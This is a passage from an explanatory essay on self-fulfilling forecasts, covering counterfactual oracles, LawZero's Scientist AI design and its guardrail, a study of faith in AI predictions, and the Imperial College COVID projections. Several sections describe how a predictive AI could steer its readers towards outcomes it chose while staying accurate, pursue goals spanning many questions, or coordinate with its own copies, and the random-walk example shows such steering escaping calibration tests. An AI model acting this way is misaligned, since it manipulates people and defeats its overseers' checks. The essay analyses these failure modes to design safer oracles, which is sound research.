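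The answer is simplest if the oracle may report only intervals, the response function is continuous and never slopes down, and the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to its individual values. The reported interval then runs from the chance with no information to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. Ignoring the tiny dip at the left end of the bank's curve, the report for calm depositors would be 8.1% to 10%, which includes both the counterfactual report and a true public forecast.

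The set still depends on what happens when the oracle gives no answer. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Without an answer, the chance is 40%, and correcting the forecast from there leads down to 10%. The smallest interval is therefore 10% to 40%, although a forecast of 90% would also have been accurate. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every fixed point, but it runs from 10% to 90%, so she learns very little from it.

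### Reactions to a missing answer

An erasure shows what people do when they expected an answer and didn't get one. Depositors who find a blank where the newspaper usually prints the forecast may fear the worst. Suppose this makes a run 70% likely. The oracle will then announce 70%, which is correct by its own standard. That announcement makes the probability of a run f(0.7) = 71.8%, even though an announcement of 10% would also have come true. The scoring rule doesn't reward the oracle for steering the outcome, but its announcement still influences the depositors, who may lose their bank as a result.

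The client can make missing forecasts less alarming by publishing the rule for erasing them. Because the draw is random, a missing forecast is no evidence about the bank, though it might be if the newspaper had chosen to withhold it. Readers who understand this will rely on other information, as the residents of the water town did when they looked at the mud in the reservoir. Erasing forecasts more often would also make the gaps seem ordinary, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for.

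To measure a 60% chance to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the client needs about 370 erased cases, or about 3,700 forecasts if it erases one in ten. A utility that makes one forecast a year can't collect that many. An oracle that learns from many kinds of question at once could need far fewer erased cases of each kind, as long as people react to blanks similarly across all of them.

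### Oracles that predict one another

Rubi and Johannes, in an essay on how oracles might generalize from their training, expect users who get a blank to ask again, perhaps in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, and the water town example shows how much damage this can do.

Suppose the town asks a second oracle of the same design whenever it erases the first one's forecast, and accepts a blank if it has to erase the second forecast too. The second oracle is scored on summers with no forecast at all, so it reports 60%. Nine times in ten residents read this, and the chance of a shortage falls to 30%. The first oracle, predicting what happens after its own erasure, does best by reporting

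0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%.

If the town replaces each erased forecast with one from another oracle, the first oracle's best answer approaches 41.4% as the chain of oracles grows. That is close to the fixed point of 40%, but the client wanted 60%. Each further oracle adds another step to the circular calculation that the utility's engineer faced at the start.

The client can forbid repeat questions but can't as easily stop other people from using their own oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is missing but people have read the other's. If the water town had two such oracles, and residents acted on the average of whatever forecasts they could read, each oracle's best report would be 0.6 minus half the other's report. This ignores the rare summers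 in which both forecasts disappear. If both oracles report the same number, it must be 40%.

So two oracles that each follow the counterfactual rule can end up publishing the fixed-point report. The residents are better off, since 40%, unlike 60%, is true once they read it. But at the bank, a pair of oracles could settle on 10%, 60% or 90%, so the client loses the protection against bad fixed points that the erasures were meant to give.

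When readers react strongly against forecasts, two such oracles can be in equilibrium without reporting fixed points, so Rubi and Johannes's conclusion that only fixed points can be equilibria isn't quite right. In the town that favours underdogs, one oracle could forecast 58% for the mayor and the other 46%. Each would be correct about an election in which voters read only the other's forecast, but neither figure is a fixed point. If voters read both and went by the average, 52%, they would give her 49%.

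If both clients used the same random draw, both forecasts would be erased together and each oracle would report 60% again. Everyone whose forecasts people read, including human forecasters, would have to agree to this. Rubi and Johannes think the only complete solution is to have the oracle predict a world where oracles can't exist. No random draw can produce such a world, so nobody knows how to train an oracle on it, and for many questions it would be too unlike ours to be informative. They also consider a compromise, where the oracle predicts what would happen if a much simpler forecaster had given its fixed answer instead. Armstrong's simulation, where every erasure published a 0, worked in much the same way.

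### From unread answers to read ones

Many different rules can produce the same answers in the cases an oracle is trained on. Rubi and Johannes raise this problem for oracles that learn from historical records, in which the oracle made no announcements. Such an oracle could learn to predict what happens if nobody reads its answer, or what happens once people have read it. Both rules fit the records perfectly because their predictions never differ there. Training therefore doesn't determine which rule the oracle will follow when people start to read its answers.

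Erasing reports after the oracle has answered does distinguish these two rules. The oracle must answer before the draw, so it can't give one number if its report will be erased and another if it will be read. If it reported the fixed point of 40%, it would be off by 20 percentage points in the summers that are scored, and training would correct it.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes an oracle that keeps learning from a random subset of rounds, and whose answers can't affect the outcomes it learns from. He quotes an argument by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that if the oracle can't predict which rounds will be selected, there can't be any noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use. An oracle that behaves well in training must therefore also behave well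 when people use its answers.

The argument depends on every kind of question sometimes being drawn for erasure. A newspaper might be willing to erase forecasts about the weather but never one about a bank run. An oracle could then learn to tell the two apart, and its training would not determine how it answers the questions that matter most. The same problem arises with any kind of question so rare that it never comes up among the erasures. "Behaving well" here means only being accurate about what would happen if nobody read the forecast, and the 70% forecast met that standard even though it caused the bank to fail.

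Dai adds that the oracle may perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions, and that training could produce a system that pursues something other than its score on the current question, even if all its answers looked right. Rubi and Johannes see some reason for optimism. An oracle that seeks the best score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which announcement would score best. When announcements can't affect outcomes, the best-scoring announcement is always the estimate itself, so training may well produce an oracle that skips the second step and reports its estimate. They would most like an oracle that ignores the effects of its answers, which is also the aim of consequence-invariant training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

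### One question at a time

Giving the oracle zero reward for answers that people read removes its incentive to steer readers only if its goal covers a single question. An oracle that aims for a high total reward over many years still has a reason to steer them, because what they do now can make later questions easier.

Suppose that residents who read a forecast of 100% mend their pipes, leaving the chance of a shortage at 10% every summer from then on. If the oracle announces 100% instead of 60%, there is a one-in-ten chance that the forecast is erased this summer, in which case the exaggeration adds 0.16 to its expected squared error. This raises its expected error by 0.016 overall. There is a nine-in-ten chance that residents read the forecast and mend their pipes. In each later summer with an erasure, the oracle's expected error is then 0.09 instead of 0.24, so the exaggeration reduces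 its error by an average of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0135 a summer. After two later summers, the total reduction is larger than the initial increase.

Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by assuming that the reward covers only one round, which ends before people read the answer. Rubi and Johannes show that if this assumption fails, the oracle's incentives depend on its exact goal. An oracle that maximizes its total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes its total inaccuracy benefits if people stop asking. Even limiting the goal to one question may not solve the problem if the oracle reasons that its copies will choose as it does. It could then give up a little accuracy on its own question, expecting other copies to do the same and make its question easier.

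In the comments on Dai's post, researchers disagreed about whether ordinary training produces an oracle with such a limited goal. Christiano said that most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, to the best performance within each round. Evan Hubinger thought that a system might still learn a goal that extends beyond the round, because such goals may be simpler. Dai replied that if the developer adjusts the system after each answer, the adjustments should gradually remove such a goal, because pursuing it makes that answer less accurate.

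Another commenter, Ofer, described a training method for which Dai's reply fails. The method scrambles the system completely after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. A system therefore lasts only as long as it keeps succeeding, and it is more likely to keep succeeding if its early answers make later questions easier. So whether an oracle has a one-question goal depends on its training method as well as its reward formula.

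### Prediction without a reward

After Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward, Armstrong (2019) described a simpler version without one in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. The oracle receives a history of past observations and its own past predictions, with a special mark wherever an erasure occurred, and predicts the next observation. The client always asks for the best prediction assuming that the next entry is an erasure mark. As long as no information leaks out, the observation that follows an erasure mark doesn't depend on the prediction, so the calculation isn't circular.

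For the water town, the oracle again answers 60%. The scored version gets a reward of zero in years when people read its forecasts, but this one can learn about the town from those years as well as from the years when its forecasts are erased. The objections about usefulness, reactions to blanks and other oracles still apply, because they concern the world the oracle predicts rather than how it learned to predict it. The worry about goals that span many questions seems weaker, since nobody has given the system a reward to accumulate, but training could still produce such a goal by accident.

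Occasional real erasures are still useful even if the client can ask the oracle what would happen after one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking how likely an event is if the AI's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. But it also warns that if such a hypothetical contradicts the system's training data, any probability could appear valid. An oracle that has never seen an erasure has no data on what people do after one. Real erasures provide some, and they let the client check the oracle's forecasts.

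The version without a reward also lets the client ask the same question twice, once with the erasure mark and once without. Without the mark, the oracle has to find a prediction that stays correct after people read it, which for the water town is 40%. Armstrong proposes using the difference between the two answers to estimate how much the prediction manipulates its readers. Here the difference is 20 percentage points, which matches how much announcing 40% lowers the chance of a shortage. But the client would actually publish 60%, which lowers it by 30 points. The estimate is even less reliable at the bank. The answer with the mark is 8.1%, but without it the oracle could return 10%, 60% or 90%, so the measured influence could be about 2, 52 or 82 points.

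## LawZero's Scientist AI: separating the prediction from the choice to announce it

Armstrong's oracle predicts only what will happen if the client erases its answer. A system that understood how people react to forecasts could also predict what would happen after a forecast of 10%, or of 90%. A separate decision-maker could then choose which forecast to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* divides the work this way in a design called Scientist AI. The paper comes from LawZero, a non-profit research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In this design, the Predictor estimates probabilities, and program code called the Scaffold queries the Predictor and decides what to release.

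LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a footballer who forecasts his own match. He can make sure he is right by predicting that his team will lose and then throwing the game. The Predictor is supposed to have no reason to do anything similar, even though it can work out the effects of each forecast.

### One question for each announcement

The founder in Heitzig's example asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If nobody gets an answer, the chance is 40%. Otherwise it is

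f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

To estimate f(p), the Predictor has to treat an announcement as something done to the world, not as evidence about it. If it learned that a well-informed forecaster had announced 90%, it could infer that the founder's product was good. But a Scaffold's considering whether to announce 90% doesn't make the product any better. The paper therefore frames the question as an intervention, a term from causal theory. The Predictor estimates the chance of success if something sets the announcement to 90%, regardless of what the facts would have led the system to say. The intervention can change its estimates of later events, such as how much investors put in, but not of anything earlier.

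| Announced chance of success | Chance that follows | Standard the announcement meets |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 40% | None, but this is the figure a counterfactual report gives |
| 0% | 5% | Score-optimal (tied) |
| 10% | 10% | Fixed-point |
| 40% | 30.8% | Counterfactual |
| 80% | 80% | Fixed-point |
| 90% | 90% | Fixed-point |
| 100% | 95% | Score-optimal (tied), and welfare-optimal if only success counts |

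The Predictor fills in the middle column and does not rank the rows. The column is like a conditional forecast, except that each entry is conditioned on an announcement instead of on people's responses. Every entry can be correct without a fixed-point calculation.

In the paper's design, the reporting standard applies to the Scaffold, which should release a fixed-point report, a number that the Predictor still gives after accounting for its release. If there are several such numbers, the Scaffold chooses among them by written criteria. If those criteria include expected results, the report is welfare-optimal among the fixed points. If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can release the number that differs least from the Predictor's forecast given that release. No part of the design searches for the score-optimal report, which here is 0% or 100%, each with an expected squared error of 0.05.

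A plain question, one that doesn't specify an announcement, also has a single answer, because the Predictor can average over the announcements the Scaffold might make, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it assigns equal probability to every number from 0% to 100%, as the paper assumes in one of its examples, the founder's average is about 46%, which is neither the counterfactual report nor any of the fixed points. The paper is also inconsistent about which number is announced. It uses the fixed point to define the harm a release might do, but the plain answer to define the system that its safety theorem covers. The two numbers are equal when a forecast affects nothing, but they are far apart in the founder's case.

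### Keeping consequences out of training

The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of records. Most of them state only who said what, so an old newspaper forecast goes in as something the newspaper announced, without implying that it was right. Training aims to make the Predictor give the probabilities that follow from these records and a broad set of starting assumptions. The paper calls a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on those records and assumptions. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because the records contain too little information.

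Consequence-invariant training never rewards, ranks or selects a version of the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Developers can't even choose between two saved versions by their accuracy in use, since a version that skilfully steered people towards its predictions would look accurate. They may, however, add what they observe to the data for a later training run. The lender did something similar when it refitted its model to records that its own scores had shaped, and its scores drifted towards a fixed point. But the Predictor's records would include each announcement as one of the causes of what followed, so it should learn the response function from them instead.

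One construction in the paper splits the training loss into two parts, one for explaining the past and the other for predicting the future. A stop-gradient prevents errors about the future from changing the Predictor's beliefs about the past. Treutlein and Hudson used the same operation, but they trained their system on events caused by its own announcements, so it could settle only at a fixed point. The Predictor's loss doesn't require it to match its own announcements, and the search for a fixed point happens outside the Predictor.

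The paper also states the requirement mathematically. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss.

A random walk shows what this rules out. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecaster announces a chance of a right step anywhere from 25% to 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is a fixed point. A system with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, so no calibration test could detect that the system was steering the marker.

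An invariant Predictor can't do this, because left and right are mirror images around zero. If it announces a 75% chance of a right step at +3, it must announce a 75% chance of a left step at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5. It could still hold the marker near zero, since that target is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's language can express them, which the paper doesn't analyse. A company's success and failure are rarely mirror images, so the formal condition may do little to protect the founder.

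### Choosing among correct forecasts

The Scaffold still has to choose whether to tell the founder 10%, 80% or 90%. The paper requires explicit, audited criteria for this choice and lists acceptable ones, including calibration on the fixed data, the size of the mismatch between p and f(p), and a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. Calibration on the fixed data is a property of the Predictor, and the mismatch is zero for all three forecasts, so neither criterion separates them. The harm criterion does, but someone has to decide what counts as harm.

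Suppose the designers define harm as a heavy loss for investors. With invented figures, the chance of such a loss is 5% if the Scaffold announces nothing, 10% if it announces a forecast of 90%, and 1% if it announces a forecast of 10%, because few people then invest. The Scaffold announces 10%, and the company will probably fail. If the designers instead defined harm as the company closing, the Predictor's estimates would be the same, but the Scaffold would announce 90% and the company would probably succeed.

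A second check, the guardrail, can withhold the chosen number. It blocks the release if the log-odds of harm would be higher than if the Scaffold released nothing, by more than a set threshold. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the number.

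The check is harder to defend in the founder's case. If some other rule had picked 90%, announcing it would raise the odds of a heavy loss from 1:19 to 1:9, or by about 0.75 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold the forecast. This would lower investors' risk of a heavy loss by five percentage points, but it would also cut the company's chance of success from 90% to 40%.

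According to the paper, the comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, and cases where it isn't need separate analysis. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run may be such a case. If a blank in the newspaper makes a run 70% likely, the guardrail will let a forecast of 60% through, because it does less damage than the blank. Silence may also be more alarming here than under Armstrong's design, where blanks are random. The guardrail withholds an answer only when it predicts that the answer would do harm, and readers who know this can infer that prediction from a blank.

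### Reporting a set

Heitzig's oracle, which reports a set of probabilities, has no such choice. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but worries that a capable system could exploit any freedom to pick among correct answers.

It isn't enough to require that the chance after announcing a set should lie somewhere in the set. The founder's 10% meets that condition by itself, and so does 90%. These two answers have nothing in common, so the oracle would have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% meets the condition too, and tells her nothing. That is why Heitzig's condition covers every part C′ of the set C that readers might act on:

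C = {f(C′) : C′ is part of C}.

The empty set counts as a part and represents getting no answer. Every permitted set therefore includes the founder's 40%, although 40% would be false if the oracle announced only that figure.

The smallest permitted interval runs from 10% to 40% because acting on 40% leads to 30.8%, acting on that leads to 22.7%, and so on down towards 10%. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, because allowing more answers can only add to the possible reactions. Unlike Simon's crossing argument, the theorem doesn't require people to react smoothly. In the town where the newspaper's word "safe" made every single-number forecast of the mayor's vote wrong, the interval from 50% to 52% would be right, as long as voters who heard a range reacted no more strongly than they would to some number in it.

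This answer has several drawbacks for the founder. She asked for a probability and gets a range 30 points wide, which may not settle whether she should take out a loan. If she needs one number, she has to make the choice the oracle declined to make, and her investors may choose a different number. The range can also affect the outcome. In Heitzig's model, ambiguity unsettles people and pulls the result back towards 40%. By his formula, announcing 10% to 40% leads to a chance of about 22%, but the oracle doesn't give that figure as its forecast. The founder also doesn't learn that a forecast of 90% would have come true too.

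Restricting the oracle to intervals makes its answers look tidier. When Heitzig allowed any set in a computer calculation with this model, the smallest set contained everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points above that range, including 27%, 31% and 40%. He concedes that such an answer is awkward to report.

His rule and the ones the Scaffold might use lead to very different reports.

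| Rule | What the founder hears |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance that the company closes | 90% |
| Lowest chance that investors lose heavily | 10% |
| Lowest expected squared error among correct forecasts | 10% or 90% (tied) |
| Start from the no-answer chance and keep correcting | 10% |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10% to 40% |
| Smallest self-consistent interval with every correct forecast in it | 10% to 90% |

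Another seemingly neutral rule is to choose the stable fixed point nearest to the no-answer chance. A fixed point is stable if repeated correction returns to it after a small error. Heitzig rejects a version of this rule for intervals. If the founder's chance without an answer were 60%, the nearest stable fixed point would be 90%, but repeated correction from 60% would lead to 54.2% and eventually to 10%, because it lowers any forecast between 10% and 80%. The nearest-point rule would switch between 10% and 90% at a no-answer chance of 50%, which has no significance for how people react.

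Heitzig presents his rule as a criterion that the Scaffold could adopt, and describes the two projects as complementary. He notes one mismatch, since the Scaffold releases a single output and his oracle reports a set. A designer would also have to decide whether to allow only intervals and whether to include every correct forecast, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. But the designer makes these decisions once, before anyone asks about a particular company, so they are hard to tailor to a particular result, harder than a definition of harm.

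Both proposals depend on knowing f, including its values for announcements that nobody has made. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests running small experiments in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the Predictor's data. It also assumes that every future event follows some mechanism already at work in the past. Heitzig lists how to estimate f as an open question, since we can observe outcomes only for the reports the oracle actually makes. An error in f could matter a great deal. If investors reacted slightly more strongly to the forecast than the Predictor expected, the founder's fixed points would lie elsewhere, or there might be only one.

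### Who does the steering

If consequence-invariant training works, it removes one kind of steering, in which a system learns to prefer certain outcomes because training rewarded it for bringing them about. But anyone who controls the Scaffold can still steer, and more easily, because the middle column of the founder's table shows which announcement produces which result. Somebody who wanted the company to succeed could drop the fixed-point requirement and announce 100%. The paper leaves deliberate misuse out of its safety argument and says its guarantees don't prevent people from building the Predictor into a system that pursues goals.

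So whoever writes the criteria gains the power to choose among outcomes. This is an improvement on the forecaster who told a newspaper's readers that a run on their bank was certain. Her preference for predictable events was a by-product of her scoring rule and nobody had to defend it, whereas an auditor can read a written criterion and object to it. But the paper doesn't say who should audit the criteria, or whether people who hear the forecast should learn that other forecasts would also have come true. It calls the definition of harm a very difficult normative question and leaves it to the designers.

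### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem is about Predictors that turn out badly in training. Call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. The theorem says that, at any step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at the start of training, among Predictors with about the same loss. C is an upper limit on how many times more common training can make the dangerous ones at a given loss. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

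The proof takes a few lines of algebra because most of the result follows from the condition that C exists. The paper argues that C and R should both be small but says that neither can be computed directly in practice. It argues for a small C on the grounds that training contains no signal pointing towards harmful consequences, so any concentration on dangerous Predictors would have to be accidental. It proves that the ideal target of training is consequence-invariant but hasn't shown that the stop-gradient construction meets the formal condition.

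The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper presents the 1% as only illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes might not be independent, because one mistaken belief about what harms people could produce all 10,000 of them.

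The argument fits performative forecasts poorly. A single number in a newspaper can cause a bank run even when the number is correct, as the 90% forecast was. Harm of this kind falls under a separate assumption, that the guarded system would be safe enough if its Predictor were perfect. The paper says designers must check or assume this for each use, because many releases that are acceptable individually could together cause greater harm. It also leaves interactions between several Predictors to future work, although with just two counterfactual oracles, each one's report changed when it took the other's effects into account.

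As of July 2026, the design was a list of requirements. The paper gives no finished algorithm for sorting records into facts and claims and leaves experimental tests of its main assumptions to later work. Heitzig's paper contains proofs and a worked numerical example.

One of several objections the LawZero paper raises against its own proposal is that a capable system trained to predict well might learn to influence what it predicts. The paper replies that the data are fixed before training, so training doesn't reward influence, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a long plan. This addresses the incentive, but doesn't by itself determine how the Predictor will answer questions unlike those in its records. Rubi and Johannes pointed out the same gap for oracles trained on history. For such questions, the LawZero paper relies on the claim that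 dangerous Predictors are rare.

Another objection is that the Predictor's answers might not reflect what it has worked out internally. The design requires it to support its answers with explicit statements and estimate the probability of each, so that auditors can inspect the reasoning. The paper says this is only a partial solution, because some internal beliefs may never appear in words. An earlier introduction to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* said the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The July text says it "is given no stake", which is a claim about the training and is easier to defend.

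### People who believed that an AI had predicted them

The Predictor's table assumes that people react to the number they hear. They may also react to knowing that a machine has made a prediction about them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants, using a game based on Newcomb's paradox. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She chooses without knowing the prediction. The contents are already fixed by then, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking only Box B.

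In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random process. Across both studies, believing in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), although no AI had predicted anything. In the third study, which used hypothetical stories such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

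These participants changed their behaviour without hearing any forecast. That is a problem for a guardrail that compares releasing an answer with withholding it, because people who get no answer may still know that a machine has made a prediction about them. But the participants had a special reason to care, because the supposed prediction decided how much money was in the box.

The fourth study looked at whether such predictions become more accurate over time. Naito and Shirado had 201 participants play five rounds and told them after each round what the AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had earned. The AI always predicted that participants in one randomly chosen group would take only Box B and that those in the other would take both boxes. Participants didn't know that the predictions never changed.

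Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI had learned nothing. The whole rise came from the group for which it always predicted that participants would take both boxes, while accuracy in the other group stayed roughly level. By the last round, only 30.6% of the first group took Box B alone, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time. Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

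The design allows a simpler explanation. In the group where accuracy rose, Box B was always empty, so people who took it alone earned nothing and people who took both earned $1. Participants could learn from this to take both boxes, whatever they thought of the AI. In the other group, taking only Box B earned $3 and taking both earned $4, so people who gave up the dollar still did well and had less reason to notice the loss. Participants' belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% on average across the rounds, so growing trust in the AI can't explain the change.

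An arbitrary prediction did make itself more accurate here, but possibly because it left a box empty rather than because it persuaded anyone. The final 30.6% was still twice the 15.3% who took only Box B under a random process in the second study, which suggests that some influence remained after repeated failure. However, the two figures come from different participants, and the 15.3% comes from a single round. To separate persuasion from payoffs, an experimenter could fill the box at random, announce an arbitrary prediction before each choice, and see whether people's choices still moved towards the prediction.

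## Epidemic projections of what happens if nobody acts

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published an estimate that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in Britain if everyone carried on as usual. Within days the government had taken measures that made the estimate impossible to check. Nobody could rerun that spring without the measures, whereas an experimenter can refill Box B and play the game again with new people.

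The estimate comes from *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The team simulated individual people, who spread the virus when they meet at home, at school, at work or in the wider community. For the main results, they assumed that each infected person at first infects 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9% of those infected die. If nobody changes their behaviour, 81% of the population catches the virus.

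The team ran the same model with several packages of measures. Mitigation slows the epidemic's growth, while suppression makes case numbers fall.

| What people do | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different from usual | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s keep their distance | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
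| Suppression: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, everyone keeps their distance | 85,000 to 98,000 | About twice capacity |
| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700 to 39,000 | Between a quarter of capacity and nearly all of it |

The suppression figures cover two years in which the government switches distancing on and off according to the weekly number of new intensive-care cases. Fewer people die if it acts earlier. If each infected person at first infects between 2.0 and 2.6 others, the range for all the suppression policies widens to between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths, compared with 410,000 to 550,000 for doing nothing.

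### What followed

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces the effects of the paper's publication. The government dropped its mitigation strategy at once and adopted almost all the recommended measures in the following days. Its scientific advisory group, SAGE, first discussed the paper on 16 March. Until then SAGE had given ministers lists of measures that might work, but two days later it told them to close the schools. The paper may also have frightened people into seeing less of each other, regardless of government orders, though van Basshuysen and colleagues consider this more speculative.

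The paper's effect is hard to separate from that of other news. Ferguson and colleagues had just used experience from Italy and the UK to revise their estimates of intensive-care demand to twice what earlier planning had assumed. They also wrote that their results had already informed policy for some weeks, so 16 March doesn't cleanly divide a period without the forecast from a period with it.

### No response and no announcement

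The figure of 510,000 assumes what the team called the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". It corresponds to the no-response number in the water town example, which was the chance of a shortage if nobody saved any water.

A counterfactual report would instead have given the number of deaths if the team had published nothing. People would still have seen the news from Italian hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour significantly without any orders, and the government already had a mitigation plan. The counterfactual figure was therefore probably well below 510,000, but the team didn't estimate it.

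This matters when estimating how many lives the paper saved. Suppose 200,000 people would have died without it and 100,000 died with it. The paper then saved 100,000 lives, but subtracting the deaths from the headline figure of 510,000 would credit it with saving 410,000.

The headline figure could also be too low even if its assumptions hold, because it leaves out the extra deaths that would occur if hospitals couldn't treat everyone. Yet in the same model, peak demand for intensive care is more than 30 times capacity.

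### The projection judged as a forecast

Critics called the Imperial model too pessimistic because far fewer people fell ill or died than it had projected for a country that took no action. According to *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, the model "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths. To assess a claim like that, readers need to know which projection the critic compared with the recorded outcomes.

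Philosophers of science such as Winsberg distinguish a prediction of what will happen from a projection of what would happen under stated assumptions. Ferguson and colleagues made this difference easy to miss. They wrote "we would predict" in the sentence that gives the 510,000 deaths, and its only reminder of the assumptions is the phrase "in an unmitigated epidemic".

Even if the model was perfect, the headline figure would look far too high if read as a forecast of what would actually happen. By their own estimates, 8,700 people would have died if the government had followed the strictest suppression policy and acted at the earliest trigger, and the headline figure would look 59 times too high. Under the weaker policy with the latest trigger, 98,000 would have died, and the same figure would look about five times too high. The apparent error would be larger in the first case only because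 the stricter, earlier response saved more lives.

Suppose that 150,000 people died over the two years (a round number for illustration). The headline figure is 3.4 times that number, and the mitigation figure is 1.7 times it. But the highest figures for suppression are too low, by about a third with schools open (98,000) and about three quarters with schools closed (39,000). The same death toll could therefore support a charge of exaggeration or of complacency, depending on which projection it is compared with.

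The model can be fairly tested only on the row that resembles what people did, and no row closely matches the British response. In the model, the government switches distancing back on whenever intensive-care cases pass the trigger, but in autumn 2020 the British government refused to impose the short lockdown that SAGE was urging.

Reading the headline as a projection also has a drawback. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, points out that anyone could defend a bad model by claiming that it would have been right if people hadn't reacted to it. It is hard to show that the figure of 510,000 deaths was exaggerated, partly because nobody can test it. Researchers can still test the assumptions behind it, such as the share of infected people who die.

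### A forecast for each response

The team may not have been able to publish any single number that stayed true. Suppose that ministers impose the strictest measures if the published figure is above 100,000 deaths, and that otherwise nobody does anything. If the team publishes 510,000, at most 39,000 people die. If it publishes 39,000, 510,000 die. Any other number would also be wrong, because figures up to 100,000 are far too low and higher ones are far too high.

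Boeken and colleagues give a yes-or-no version. Policymakers impose distancing if the announced chance of many COVID cases is above 50%, and there are many cases if and only if they don't impose it. No announced probability can be correct, as with the opponent who set out to falsify every forecast, though these policymakers only want to keep people well.

The remedy is a conditional forecast. Here, the forecaster reports that a large number of cases is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers compare the two statements, choose distancing, and see few cases, and both statements are correct. Climate scientists do much the same when they publish future temperatures for several levels of emissions.

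Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct if its figures are right for every response that could follow the announcement, and counterfactually correct if they are also right for the responses that won't. In the example, the forecaster could have put the chance of many cases without distancing at 50% instead of 100%. Policymakers would still have chosen distancing, so nobody could have found the mistake in the record. A forecaster paid for accuracy may even gain by misstating such a figure. The projection of 510,000 deaths can't be checked against the record either, because it assumes a response that Britain didn't choose.

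### Forecast-invariance

The pair of statements works because distancing has the same effect on cases whatever the forecaster announced. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. An outcome is forecast-invariant, given a response, if for every response a and every forecast F

P(outcome | response a, after announcing F) = P(outcome | response a).

The announcement may change which response people choose, but not what happens once they have chosen it. So there is exactly one correct conditional forecast, and it is the same whether or not anyone publishes it.

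Their theorem concerns a forecaster who knows which variables can affect which others, but not how. When no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the announcement can affect the outcome through the named response alone.

The water town's forecasts for each level of saving illustrated the "if". For the "only if", Boeken and colleagues construct a world in which forecasts also affect the outcome by a second route, so that no set of published figures can be entirely correct. Suppose the government might choose either response, and people take private precautions whenever any published figure is "many cases", whatever the government orders. There are always few cases with these precautions and many without them. If one of the figures is "many cases", there will be few, so that figure is wrong. If none of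 them is, there will be many, so they are all wrong.

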